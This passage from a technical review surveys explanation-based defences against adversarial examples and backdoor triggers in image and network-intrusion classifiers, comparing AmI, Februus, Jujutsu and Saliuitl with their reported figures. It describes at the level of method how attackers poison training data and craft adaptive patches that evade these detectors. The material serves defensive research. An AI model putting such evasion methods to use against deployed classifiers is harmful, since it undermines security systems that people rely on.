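Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, made this comparison on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. They took 100 records from each and listed the ten most important features before and after DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The table gives the average share of the ten features that stayed on the list. The last column gives the overlap expected for two random lists of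 ten, which is ten divided by the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP | LIME | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

On BoT-IoT, the SHAP list after the attack overlapped with the original no more than a random list would. On Edge-IIoT, eight of the top ten features stayed on the list. The significance of the Edge-IIoT result depends on how often the attack worked, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its text describes label changes on Edge-IIoT as infrequent, but its table of success rates puts them at about 85%. If the table is right, an attack can usually change the label while leaving most of the top ten features in place.

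The choice of explanation method also made a large difference. LIME's lists were more stable than SHAP's on all three datasets, which helps an analyst who reads them but makes attacks harder to detect from changes in the lists. This stability did not make LIME more accurate. When Munilla and Khammas added a meaningless feature to the BoT-IoT data, LIME ranked it at the top after the attack.

Munilla and Khammas measured the shift but did not build a detector. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) did both in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*. They trained two recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences, to sort short runs of traffic into ten classes. Both networks classified about 96% of clean inputs correctly. FGSM reduced their accuracy to 61% and 51%, and PGD with the same budget reduced it to 33% and 35%.

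Their main measure is drift, the average absolute difference between an input's SHAP values before and after the attack:

D(x) = (1/F) · Σⱼ | φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′) |

where x is the clean input, x′ the attacked one, F the number of features and φⱼ the SHAP value of feature j. The detector raised an alarm if the drift was high or if the two lists of top features had little in common.

In a test on 100 inputs, the detector had an AUC of 0.82 for one network and 0.75 for the other. A small statistical model that combined several measures of change reached 0.88 and 0.87. Maseno and colleagues then ran the simpler detector on 2,000 inputs, where its AUCs were 0.70 and 0.73. It caught a little over 70% of the attacks, but its false positive rates of about 15% and 14% are far too high for a system that checks millions of records a day.

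The distributions of drift help explain these modest results. Attacked inputs clustered in a middle band, while normal inputs spread across a wider range that extended above and below it, so no single threshold can separate the two groups.

Even these figures come from an easier problem than a real monitor would face. Drift compares an attacked input with its clean version, which a deployed system never sees. In the smaller test, the researchers also perturbed every input and counted it as attacked only if its label changed, so the detector was separating successful perturbations from failed ones. A practical detector has to classify an explanation without a clean version for comparison, for example by using an autoencoder trained on the explanations of clean inputs.

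### How AmI works

The longest dispute about detecting attacks from explanations concerns AmI, a detector for face recognition. Tao and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. They argued that a network's answers on ordinary faces follow from features that people recognise, while its answers on adversarial examples rarely do. If so, making the network rely more on these features should change its answers on adversarial examples but not on ordinary faces.

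AmI first finds the neurons tied to each of four features: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. It replaces one feature, such as the nose, with another person's and records which neurons change. It then keeps the nose, replaces the rest of the face, and records which neurons stay the same. Neurons that pass both tests count as witnesses for the nose.

The next step is to make a second copy of the network with stronger witnesses and weaker non-witnesses. The activation v of a witness neuron becomes

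v′ = 1.15 · v + (1 − e^(−(v − m)/(β·σ))) · v

where m is the lowest activation among the witnesses, σ is their standard deviation and β is a setting with a default value of 60. A smaller β means more strengthening. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, the default multiplies the activation by about 1.20, a β of 8 multiplies it by 1.46, and a β of 5 by 1.60. Non-witness neurons with unusually high activations shrink according to a similar formula, though only slightly at the default setting.

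Finally, AmI runs each photograph through both networks and flags it if they give different names. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) points out that only the disagreement matters. AmI flags a photograph even if both names are wrong, as long as they differ.

One published NIPS review of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) praised the idea but questioned how easily it would extend beyond faces. All faces share a short list of parts, unlike most other types of input.

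### The dispute over AmI

Within months, Carlini (2019) published a rebuttal, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, which concluded that AmI is not robust. Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong name, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, even when they were designed without regard to the defence. By this account, AmI offers no more protection against untargeted attacks than the original network has by itself.

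Ma and Ye (2025) re-examined both papers in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They ran the published code on the published data and could not reproduce the original detection rates at the default setting. They then varied β and found a value for each attack that reproduced the 2018 figure exactly. The glasses attacks use printed spectacle frames, and BIM is closely related to PGD.

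| Attack | Detected, 2018 paper | Detected at β = 60 | β that matched the 2018 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second version | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second version | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the high figures came from tuning β, which the original paper doesn't clearly define or describe adjusting. The match is strong circumstantial evidence for this. Such tuning would also be a serious problem in practice, because the best β depends on the attack and a defender has to choose β before knowing which attack will come.

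Their second experiment concerns Carlini's result. They used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 C&W attacks and ran them through AmI, first at the default setting and then with β set to 5. The table sorts the outcomes by whether the attack fooled the original network and whether AmI flagged the input.

| Original network | AmI | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fooled | Not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
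| Not fooled | Flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Fooled | Not flagged | 3 | 0 |
| Fooled | Flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Total | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At the default setting, AmI missed three attacks that fooled the network. With β at 5, it caught all three, which Ma and Ye describe as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's conditions. They suggest that Carlini tested AmI only at its default setting.

The same column of the table shows that, with β at 5, AmI also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs that had not fooled the original network, or 91.9%. At the default setting, this rate was 0.2%. The stronger adjustment distorts the second network so much that its output differs from the first network's on almost every input, so AmI flags nearly every input, whether or not it is a successful attack. Because AmI flagged 100% of the successful attacks and 91.9% of the rest, a flag raises the odds that an input is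 a successful attack by only about 9%.

These 5,385 inputs were failed attacks rather than clean photographs. A failed perturbation might still make the two networks disagree, so the false positive rate on clean photographs could be lower than 91.9%. Ma and Ye do not report that rate for this setting, although they criticise the original paper for overlooking false positives.

Oddly, the unmodified network was also fooled 13 times in one column and 1,320 times in the other, although β has no effect on that network. The second run covered 2,441 more attacks, which would have to include nearly all the successes. Ma and Ye do not explain this. They did find that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the machine-learning software, so the experiment may not have been fully stable, but they tested this on only four to six photographs per system.

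Ma and Ye also object that Carlini evaluated AmI on examples that fool both networks in the same way, which are the ones AmI can't detect. But an attacker can discard failed attempts and use any input that AmI misses. Carlini's method is therefore fair if such an input exists for nearly every photograph. This is hard to judge because Carlini did not publish the number of examples.

The two re-examinations are compatible. AmI misses attacks at its default setting, and the setting that caught them in Ma and Ye's experiment flagged almost everything. The attacks in that experiment were not designed to evade that setting, so an attacker who knew the value of β might still get past it.

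### Attacks that keep the explanation normal

The detectors described so far rely on a side effect of the attack, which an attacker who knows about them can try to suppress. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied attacks that aim to produce both a wrong label of the attacker's choice and an attribution map that looks like the clean image's. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

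The experiments used two ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images each, and four types of explanation. The first was the plain gradient, and the second was class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. The third was a separate network trained to produce the explanation map directly. The fourth searches for the smallest image region that would change the prediction if replaced by noise.

The second goal barely interfered with the first. The attacks produced the chosen label on every image for three of the explanation methods and on 96% to 98% of images for the fourth, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. The classifiers gave the wrong labels average probabilities of 0.98 or more.

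Zhang and colleagues measured how normal the maps looked by dividing the highlighted area that two maps share by the total area highlighted in either one. Identical maps score 1, and they counted a map as plausible above 0.5, which all four methods exceeded on average. For the trained network, the overlap with the clean map was 0.29 after ordinary PGD and 0.93 after the two-goal attack. For the search method, it rose from 0.21 to 0.65. In a skin cancer classifier, where doctors might rely on the map to check the diagnosis, the overlap was above 0.62 for every method.

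The maps of ordinary PGD attacks, by contrast, were easy to recognise as abnormal. In these tests, Premise 2 therefore held when the attacker ignored the explanation but largely failed when the attacker took it into account.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the classifier and the explanation method are partly independent. An explanation describes only one aspect of what the classifier computes, so an attacker may be able to change the label without changing that aspect. To test this, they designed attacks to produce explanation maps unrelated to the image, such as a highlighted circle or rectangle in a random place. The attacks still produced the chosen label at least 99% of the time, and the resulting maps were much closer to the target shape than to the unaltered image's map. The attacks could also give an image the label of one class and a map taken from an image of another.

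If the conjecture is right, an attack prepared for one explanation method should also often fail against another, because each method captures a different aspect. The results mostly support this. An attack that targeted the gradient map changed that map by an average of only 0.04 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1. The same attack changed the class activation map by 0.24, about as much as ordinary PGD did (0.22).

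A defender could run several explanation methods and check whether any of them produces an abnormal map. Zhang and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. They note that the methods often disagree even on clean images, and that an attacker could target all of them at once. After they retrained one explanation method on examples of the attack, the attacked maps became distinguishable again.

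### How much an explanation has to change

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that an attack's effect on explanation maps is harder to hide than earlier work suggested, because that work compared maps for only one class. An attack that turns "monkey" into "fish" has to lower the score for monkey relative to that for fish, so the comparison should include the maps for both.

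Write A(x, c) for the attribution map of input x for class c, and f_c(x) for the score that the classifier gives that class before converting scores to probabilities. Let y be the correct label and y′ the attacker's. Boopathy and colleagues measure the discrepancy between the clean input x and the attacked input x′ as

D = ½ ( ‖A(x, y) − A(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖A(x, y′) − A(x′, y′)‖₁ )

where the p = 1 norm adds up the absolute changes at all pixels. They prove that for every successful attack

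D ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_y′(x) )

The right-hand side is half the classifier's margin for the correct label on the clean image. It doesn't depend on the size or type of the perturbation.

The proof relies on completeness, the property that the attributions for a class add up to the score of that class. If the score for a class changes by 3, its pixel attributions must change by at least 3 in total. Suppose a clean image scores 9 for monkey and 3 for fish. The attacker has to close a gap of 6, for example by lowering monkey to 6 and raising fish to 6. The monkey and fish maps then each change by at least 3, so D is at least 3, half the original gap. This minimum is the same however the attacker closes the gap.

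In their experiments, attacks that tried to minimise this discrepancy had little success, even with larger perturbation budgets. When the attack preserved only the monkey map, the fish map still changed a lot. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who matched one map per image. Zhang and colleagues also derived a related bound for integrated gradients, but concluded that it might be too loose to stop an attack in practice.

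The bound applies to class activation maps and, with a suitable baseline image, to integrated gradients, because these are complete, meaning that their values add up to the class score. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which generally isn't complete. It is also of little use for images the classifier was already unsure about, since their margin is small.

The main obstacle to detection is again the lack of the clean input. The theorem guarantees that the attack changes the image's fish map, but a detector has only the attacked image, whose map may look ordinary next to the maps of real fish. The change can also be a slight increase or decrease in values across the whole map. Many programs rescale a heat map before displaying it, so a person might see no difference.

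Boopathy and colleagues therefore used the measure in training, when the clean images are available, to keep classifiers' maps stable under perturbation. They then attacked the classifiers with 200 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their two versions had robust accuracies of 27% and 29%, compared with 17% for ordinary adversarial training. A version that stabilised only the map for the correct class reached 6.5%, which supports their case for including both classes. All these accuracies are low, but they suggest that a classifier whose explanations are hard to change is also harder to fool.

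### The question in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies treat explanations as a supplementary warning sign. Maseno and colleagues recommend using drift to decide which suspicious traffic an analyst should examine first, alongside a classifier that is itself robust. Ma and Ye still consider explanation-based detection promising, but want researchers to report false positives as well as missed attacks and to repeat their tests on different systems.

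In 2019, Fidel and colleagues postponed testing against attackers who take the explanation into account, and these newer detection studies also lack that test. Maseno and colleagues list such attackers among the cases they did not cover, and Ma and Ye reused attacks prepared for AmI's default setting. One security expert whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed warned that an attacker could design an input to produce whatever spread of attributions the detector expects.

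Whether premise 2 holds for hybrid defences therefore depends on the attacker. Attacks that ignore the explanation often leave a trace in it, though the strength of that trace depends on the data and the explanation method. When the attacker also targets the explanation, the trace can become too faint to use, unless the generative model makes it harder to manipulate the prediction and the explanation together. Only testing the generative model and the explanation method jointly can establish whether it does.

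## Finding and repainting visible patches and backdoor triggers

According to premise 3, the trace that an attack leaves in an explanation shows where to restore the input. Adversarial patches and backdoor triggers suit this premise best. Each occupies a small region, which must influence the classifier more than the rest of the picture to force the same label on any photograph. A map of influential pixels should therefore peak on the patch or trigger. The attacker also leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so an inpainting model can use it to fill in the region.

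Even then, the map gives only a location. A defence also needs a way to decide whether to change the image at all, since most images contain no patch, and new content to fill the region it removes.

### Masking and inpainting without a generative model

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) compared a patch to a watermark on a photograph and borrowed techniques for removing watermarks. The defence has a "non-blind" version, in which the defender already knows where the patch is and only has to repaint that area, and a "blind" version, in which the defender has to find the patch first.

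The blind version uses guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Influential pixels are thinly scattered in ordinary photographs, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The defence keeps the pixels above a threshold, closes small gaps between them, drops any region below a minimum area, and blanks out the remaining regions. It does this to every image, without a separate test for an attack.

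Neither version uses a generative model. The blind version leaves the hole blank. The non-blind version fills it with an algorithm by Alexandru Telea, which works inwards from the edge and estimates each missing pixel u from the known pixels v around it:

I(u) = Σ_v w(u, v) · [ I(v) + ∇I(v) · (u − v) ] / Σ_v w(u, v)

Here I is the brightness, ∇I is its local slope, and w is a weight for each neighbour. The algorithm doesn't learn from other images, so it can fill a gap in the sky but can't reconstruct a missing eye.

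Hayes tested the defence on 400 ImageNet photographs using two attacks, Brown and colleagues' "toaster" patch and LaVAN, which fits a patch to a particular image and position. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the defence corrected on one network, VGG-19.

| Patch size (share of image) | LaVAN, location known | LaVAN, location found | Toaster, location known | Toaster, location found |
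|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 67.2% | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 66.2% | 9.0% |

Without a defence, the blind-test LaVAN attacks succeeded on 71.1% of images with the smallest patches and 99.5% with the largest. The defence does almost as well when it has to find a small patch as when it is told where the patch is. For patches covering a quarter of the image, it does more than 50 percentage points worse when it has to find them, although part of that gap comes from blanking the region instead of filling it.

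Weak attacks were harder to find than strong ones. When LaVAN stopped as soon as the prediction changed to any other label, the blind version corrected 63.0% of attacks at the 2% size, compared with 99.0% when the location was known. A patch that only just changes the label leaves a fainter cluster on the map. The blind version mislabelled 12% of clean images, which lowered the network's standard accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

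Hayes then attacked the blind version, knowing how it works but not its exact thresholds. The defence looks for dense clusters, so the attack spread out the altered pixels while still changing 2% of the total. The defence corrected 98.0% of attacks when the altered pixels formed one block, 29.9% when they were spread over a quarter of the image, and 4.6% when they could be anywhere. Without the defence, the attack's success rate rose from 71.1% to 80.5% as the pixels were spread out.

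### Februus: a stop sign with a sticker

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) pairs an explanation method with a true generative model to counter backdoor triggers. It is intended for users who obtained a network from an untrusted supplier and can't retrain it. Because systems such as self-driving cars must act on every image, even a suspicious one, Februus cleans all inputs without trying to detect attacks.

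One of their tests used photographs of Belgian traffic signs, 224 pixels on a side. The attack places a flower sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, in the middle of the sign. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images, so that the network learned to label any sign with the flower "speed limit". A stop sign with the sticker then goes through these steps:

1. The backdoored network labels the photograph "speed limit".
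2. Februus runs Grad-CAM on that label. For each activation grid a_i in the last convolutional layer, it computes a weight α_i, the average gradient of the speed-limit score over the grid's positions. The heat map is ReLU(Σ_i α_i a_i), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for "speed limit" remains. The map peaks on the flower.
3. Februus rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, takes the region above a threshold (0.5 for this dataset), and covers it with a plain grey box.
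4. A GAN fills the box with content that fits the surrounding sign.
5. The same backdoored network labels the repaired photograph "stop".

The defence leaves the backdoor in the network but stops the trigger from reaching it. To train the GAN, Doan and colleagues cut holes of random size and position in unlabelled clean images. One discriminator evaluated the whole restored image and another only the filled region, which trained the generator to produce sharp fills that fit the scene. They chose the removal threshold once for each task, removing as much as possible while keeping the accuracy loss on their own clean test images below 2%.

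| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.79% → 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 100% → 0.00% | 96.78% → 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% → 0.12% | 97.04% → 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% → 0.00% | 91.86% → 91.79% | 91.78% |

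The Belgian test set has 2,534 images, so an attack success rate of 0.12% corresponds to about three signs. The GAN matters as well as the map, because blanking the region without refilling it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

On both sets of traffic signs, Februus did better on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because it repaints the area where the heat map peaks, and the heat map always peaks somewhere. On a triggered sign that area is the sticker, which the network doesn't need in order to recognise the sign, but on a clean sign it is the part that identifies the sign.

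Doan and colleagues also tested Februus against adaptive attackers. Networks with two different triggers were no harder to protect, with attack success of at most 0.04%. A "partial" backdoor, which responds to the trigger only on images of certain people, was harder to defend against. Februus reduced its success from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on triggered faces was 83.61%. The label in such a network depends on both the face and the trigger, so the heat map may focus less on the trigger.

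An attacker who controls training can also try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM, which the researchers tested by adding a penalty to the training loss for any heat-map activity on triggered images. A small penalty had little or no effect on the defence. A large one lowered both the network's accuracy and the attack's success, and the network's average confidence dropped below 20%, which a buyer would take as a warning. Adding noise to a triggered photograph could mislead Grad-CAM, but noise strong enough to do so also stopped the trigger from working.

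These results are more encouraging than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on ordinary classifiers changed the label without changing the map. But those attacks could alter every pixel and tailor each perturbation to one image, while a trigger has to work on every image it appears in. Doan and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could mislead Grad-CAM by altering only the trigger.

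### Jujutsu: testing the suspect region on other images

An adversarial patch may influence a network less strongly than a backdoor trigger does, because it has to exploit an untampered network rather than one that has learned to respond to it. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) ran Februus's published code on adversarial patches in face recognition, after checking that it reproduced the original backdoor results. The network labelled only 0.2% of the attacked faces correctly. The patch's influence often fell below Februus's fixed threshold, so Februus missed it. A different threshold might have helped, but Februus sets its threshold from clean images alone.

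Jujutsu looks for the most influential region in each image, however weak its influence. It uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image to reduce speckle. It then replaces each pixel's score with the average over a 51-by-51-pixel neighbourhood, so that a dense patch stands out more than a single bright pixel, and draws a box covering about 20% of the image around the highest-scoring pixel. Without the averaging step, detection in one test fell from 98.35% to 91.93%.

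The box may contain a patch or just an important part of an ordinary photograph. To find out, Jujutsu pastes the box's contents into two other photographs from a private collection, over each photograph's least influential pixels to avoid covering the main object. A patch designed to work on any image should force its label on these photographs too, while a piece of a normal object usually won't. If both altered photographs get the same label as the suspect image, Jujutsu treats the image as attacked.

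A GAN called PICNet then fills the box, and the classifier labels the result. If the label is unchanged, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false and keeps the original label. This second check works because removing a patch should change the label, while repainting part of a normal object often won't.

Chen and colleagues tested square patches covering 5% to 7% of each image. The images came from ImageNet, its ten-class subset ImageNette, CelebA (celebrity faces) and Places365 (scenes). The table shows results averaged over patch sizes when Jujutsu repaints the whole box.

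| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attacks detected | False positives, after first and second check | Correct label after GAN fill | Correct label after blanking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.4% | 96.9% | 4.0% → 1.7% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| ImageNette | 99.1% | 99.7% | 8.8% → 0.9% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 93.1% | 87.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 64.6% | 48.1% |
| Places365 | 96.9% | 99.1% | 0.5% → 0.2% | 81.4% | 75.1% |

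The last two columns show accuracy on adversarial examples, which Chen and colleagues define as images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. These accuracies can therefore exceed the classifier's standard accuracy, which was 74.2% on ImageNet.

Comparing these two columns shows how much the generative model contributes. It adds 16 points over blanking the box for faces, but only about two for ImageNet, where the rest of the object is usually enough to recognise it. Removing three quarters of the suspect pixels cancelled the attacker's label in over 99.9% of adversarial examples, so most of the remaining errors on ImageNet are images where the classifier no longer gave the attacker's label but still gave a wrong one.

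Repainting with the GAN can also give lower accuracy than blanking the pixels. When Jujutsu repainted only a random quarter of the pixels in the box, 42.0% of the attacked ImageNet images received the correct label, compared with 58.2% when it blanked the same share. The GAN rebuilds missing pixels from their neighbours, many of which still belonged to the patch in this case.

In a physical test, the researchers printed the toaster patch and filmed it beside a phone. The patch fooled the classifier in 80% of the frames. With half of the box repainted, Jujutsu labelled 95.3% of the attacked frames correctly and had false positives on 3.0% of the frames without a patch.

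Chen and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. The first trained a patch to force its target label while keeping the saliency scores inside it close to zero. Its success rate against Jujutsu averaged 4.9%, compared with 99% for patches against undefended networks. The two aims conflict because a patch has to influence the network's output to change the label. Training one Places365 patch took about 18 days, even after the researchers had reduced SmoothGrad from 50 noisy copies to 5. They also trained it on 200 images instead of the usual 2,000, so an attacker with more resources might do better.

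The second attack trained patches to survive partial repainting. It succeeded 48% of the time on average when the defender repainted half of the box, and 22% when the defender repainted the whole box. Jujutsu never flagged some of these patches because they were weaker than usual and failed to control the other photographs.

The transplant test also depends on the attack targeting one particular label. For untargeted attacks, the researchers had to drop the test and repaint every image. The classifier then labelled 55.2% of attacked images correctly, but the false positive rate rose to 44%.

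### Saliuitl: many thresholds and several patches

Februus depends on a single threshold and Jujutsu on a single box. *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) depends on neither and makes no assumption about the number or shape of the patches.

Saliuitl builds a map by adding up the activations in an early layer of the network. The map shows where the first filters respond strongly, whatever label the network ends up giving, so it is not an attribution map. Saliuitl then fills the hole with biharmonic inpainting, which stretches a smooth surface across it and is not generative. This means Saliuitl is not quite a hybrid defence, but it still tests premise 3 in a broader sense, because it uses an internal map of the network to choose what to repaint.

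To detect attacks, Saliuitl applies 20 thresholds to the map, from zero to 95% of its highest value. At each threshold it records four numbers: how many positions exceed the threshold, how many clusters they form, and the mean and spread of the distances within clusters. A small neural network learns to distinguish attacked images from clean ones by how these numbers change as the threshold rises. If the network judges an image clean, Saliuitl returns the classifier's usual output.

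Saliuitl repairs only flagged images. It starts with the highest threshold, inpaints the few pixels under the clusters that exceed it, and runs the classifier again. It keeps lowering the threshold and inpainting a larger area until the label changes or the area would cover half the image. In object detection, where the attacker hides objects such as pedestrians, it continues after finding a hidden object in case there are others.

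The next table covers image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and an object detector on INRIA (photographs of people) and Pascal VOC (everyday objects). "Recovered" is the share of successful attacks for which Saliuitl restored the original prediction. "Lost" is the share of the same images that it got wrong without the patch. Attack success rates come from the supplement to *Saliuitl*.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success, undefended | Recovered | Lost |
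|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one patch | 89.6% | 88.7% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 94.3% | 85.4% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet, four patches | 98.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one patch | 50.2% | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, four patches | 79.2% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| INRIA, patch on one object | 22.9% | 59.1% | 1.5% |
| INRIA, patch on every object | 62.2% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| Pascal VOC, patch on one object | 28.5% | 54.0% | 2.9% |
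| Pascal VOC, patch on every object | 57.7% | 39.6% | 1.0% |

Judging by the reported figures, the success rate of single-patch attacks on ImageNet fell from about 90% to about 10%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried 100 settings for the detector's alarm level and reported the best one for each type of attack, while a real defender has to choose one setting in advance. The team tuned the competing defences in a similar way, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute figures.

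In Saliuitl's adaptive test on INRIA, the attacker knew the whole defence and trained the patch both to hide people and to lower the score of the defence's detector. This reduced detection and recovery, but it also made the patch much less effective at hiding people. The attack did not target the repair step. In classification, Saliuitl stops at the first change of label, even if the new label is also wrong, so the stopping rule might be another weak point.

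### When the most influential region is the object itself

Even a clean photograph has a region that influences the classifier most, and it is often the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Hayes's blind defence blanks this region whenever it is dense and large enough, which is consistent with the defence's 12% error rate on clean images. Februus repaints the region, using a cautious threshold and a good GAN to limit the damage. Its losses ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points and were largest on traffic signs, where a small area may contain most of the information that identifies the sign.

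Jujutsu's transplant test fails when the object fits inside the box. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the box contained a Chihuahua. Pasting the box's contents into a photograph of a wading bird made the classifier label that photograph "Chihuahua" too, so the test treated the dog as a patch. This explains why false positives were common for objects and absent for faces, where the box held only part of a face.

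The second check clears many of these images, depending on how much of the box Jujutsu repaints. When it repainted a quarter or half of the box, the Chihuahua was still recognisable and the label stayed the same, so Jujutsu withdrew the alarm. When it repainted three quarters or more, the label changed and the false alarm remained. Repainting less therefore protects clean images but leaves more of a real patch in place, a weakness that the second adaptive attack exploited.

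Saliuitl avoids most of the problem by using early activations, where a patch's dense texture differs from a natural object's, however important the object is. Its loss on clean images was below 1% for square patches on ImageNet. It did worse on triangular patches, with a 6.1% loss and only 50.7% recovery, though these attacks rarely worked even without a defence.

### When the patch covers the evidence

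Finding a patch is not enough to restore an image if the patch hides information that appears nowhere else in it. For example, a sticker over the number on a speed-limit sign leaves the round shape and red border visible. A good generative model can paint a convincing number there, but nothing in the picture determines which number is correct.

The experiments approach this case by making patches larger. Even when given the patch's exact location, Hayes's defence corrected only about two thirds of attacks in which the patch covered a quarter of the image. Doan and colleagues enlarged the trigger on German traffic signs to the same size. Februus still held attack success to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%, so nearly one sign in five was misclassified. Accuracy began to decline once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image.

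Faces pose the same problem at smaller sizes. Jujutsu detected 87.8% of the attacks on CelebA but restored the correct name in only 64.6%, because the GAN could only infer a particular person's missing features from the rest of the face. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the box from 12% to 30% of the image, detection on ImageNet rose from 91.9% to 99.1%, but correct labels fell from 81.9% to 63.1% because the GAN had to fill in more of the original content.

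*DiffPAD*, which repairs images with a diffusion model, includes a proof that an upper bound on the restoration error grows in proportion to the size of the patch. Saliuitl's smooth fill doesn't try to recreate missing details, so it depends entirely on what remains visible. When too little remains, it is safer to report the attack and withhold a label. Jujutsu and Saliuitl allow this because they flag an attack before repairing the image, whereas Februus doesn't indicate when it has removed something important.

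### Several patches

An attacker might split a patch into pieces to defeat a defence that looks for one region. Februus handles split patches fairly well because it masks every part of the heat map above the threshold. After cleaning, a trigger in two pieces succeeded 0.32% of the time, and accuracy on the triggered faces was 91.42%.

Jujutsu's single box can't cover patches that are far apart, so Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure until the most influential region no longer controlled how other photographs were classified. They still detected over 96% of attacks with two or three patches. The share of correct labels fell from 73.1% with two patches to 47.0% with three, because each round repaints another fifth of the image.

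Saliuitl's recovery rate on ImageNet fell by only about four points when the number of patches rose from one to four and the total patched area stayed the same, even though its detector was trained only on single square patches. An earlier defence, Themis, uses a square window to search the activation map for one patch of known maximum size. It recovered 92.9% of single-patch attacks, more than Saliuitl, but only 17.9% of attacks with two patches and 9.5% with four. Much of its success evidently depended on the assumption of a single patch.

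Some newer defences locate patches without an explanation method. *SuperPure* (2025) enlarges the image with a GAN trained on clean photographs and compares the result with the original. The GAN changes patch pixels more than natural ones, so the comparison provides a mask for both single and scattered patches. *DiffPAD* uses one diffusion model both to find the patch and to fill it. Premise 3 may therefore be true of patches but unnecessary, if the generative model can locate the patch on its own.

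### Triggers spread over the whole image

An attacker who controls the training data can use a faint pattern over the whole picture as a backdoor trigger, instead of a sticker, so that no region stands out. Hayes's scattered pixels come closest to this among the experiments here. They reduced the defence from 98.0% to 4.6% while changing only one pixel in fifty.

Doan and colleagues exclude triggers that cover the whole image by considering only objects that someone could place in a real scene. Februus would either miss most of such a trigger or mask so much of the image that the GAN had nothing left to work from. Jujutsu assumes one continuous patch, and the box it copies into other photographs would contain only a fifth of the pattern, perhaps too little to control their labels. Saliuitl would first have to detect an attack unlike any in its detector's training data. If it did, it would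 inpaint larger and larger areas, up to half the image. If the label still had not changed, it would return the attacker's label.

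## Using explanations to guide the removal of faint perturbations

An attacker who uses faint perturbations can change every pixel, so an explanation cannot separate altered areas from untouched ones, but it can show where the changes are likely to do the most harm. A slight change to a patch of sky that the classifier ignores does little damage, while the same change to a dog's face may alter the label. For faint perturbations, premise 3 therefore becomes the weaker claim that a defence should restore the influential areas thoroughly and treat the rest lightly.

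The area that an explanation marks as influential usually contains the object itself, as it does in the photographs that patch defences damage by mistake. When a patch defence finds its target, it removes pixels that the attacker replaced. But a faint perturbation leaves every pixel close to its original value, so thorough restoration discards a lot of real information to remove a small change.

### CIIDefence

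In *CIIDefence*, Gupta and Rahtu (2019) rebuild only the small areas that matter most to the current classification. They argue that filling a few small holes is much easier than reconstructing a whole image, and that the perturbation is most prominent in these areas. They find these areas by computing class activation maps for several top-ranked labels. The correct label often still ranks high after an attack, so these maps are more likely to cover the real object than a map for the wrong label alone.

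An inpainting model fills the selected areas, and wavelet denoising, which suppresses weak fine detail, cleans the rest. The defence then combines the two results:

I_r = M · I_i + (1 − M) · I_d

Here M is 1 in the selected areas and 0 elsewhere, I_i is the inpainted image, and I_d is the denoised image. The classifier receives I_r.

*Supplementary material for CIIDefence* compares the defence with pixel deflection, an earlier method that also uses class activation maps but averages them into one. The table gives the share of images classified correctly. The 99.2% on clean images suggests that the test set was mostly images the network already labelled correctly.

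| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
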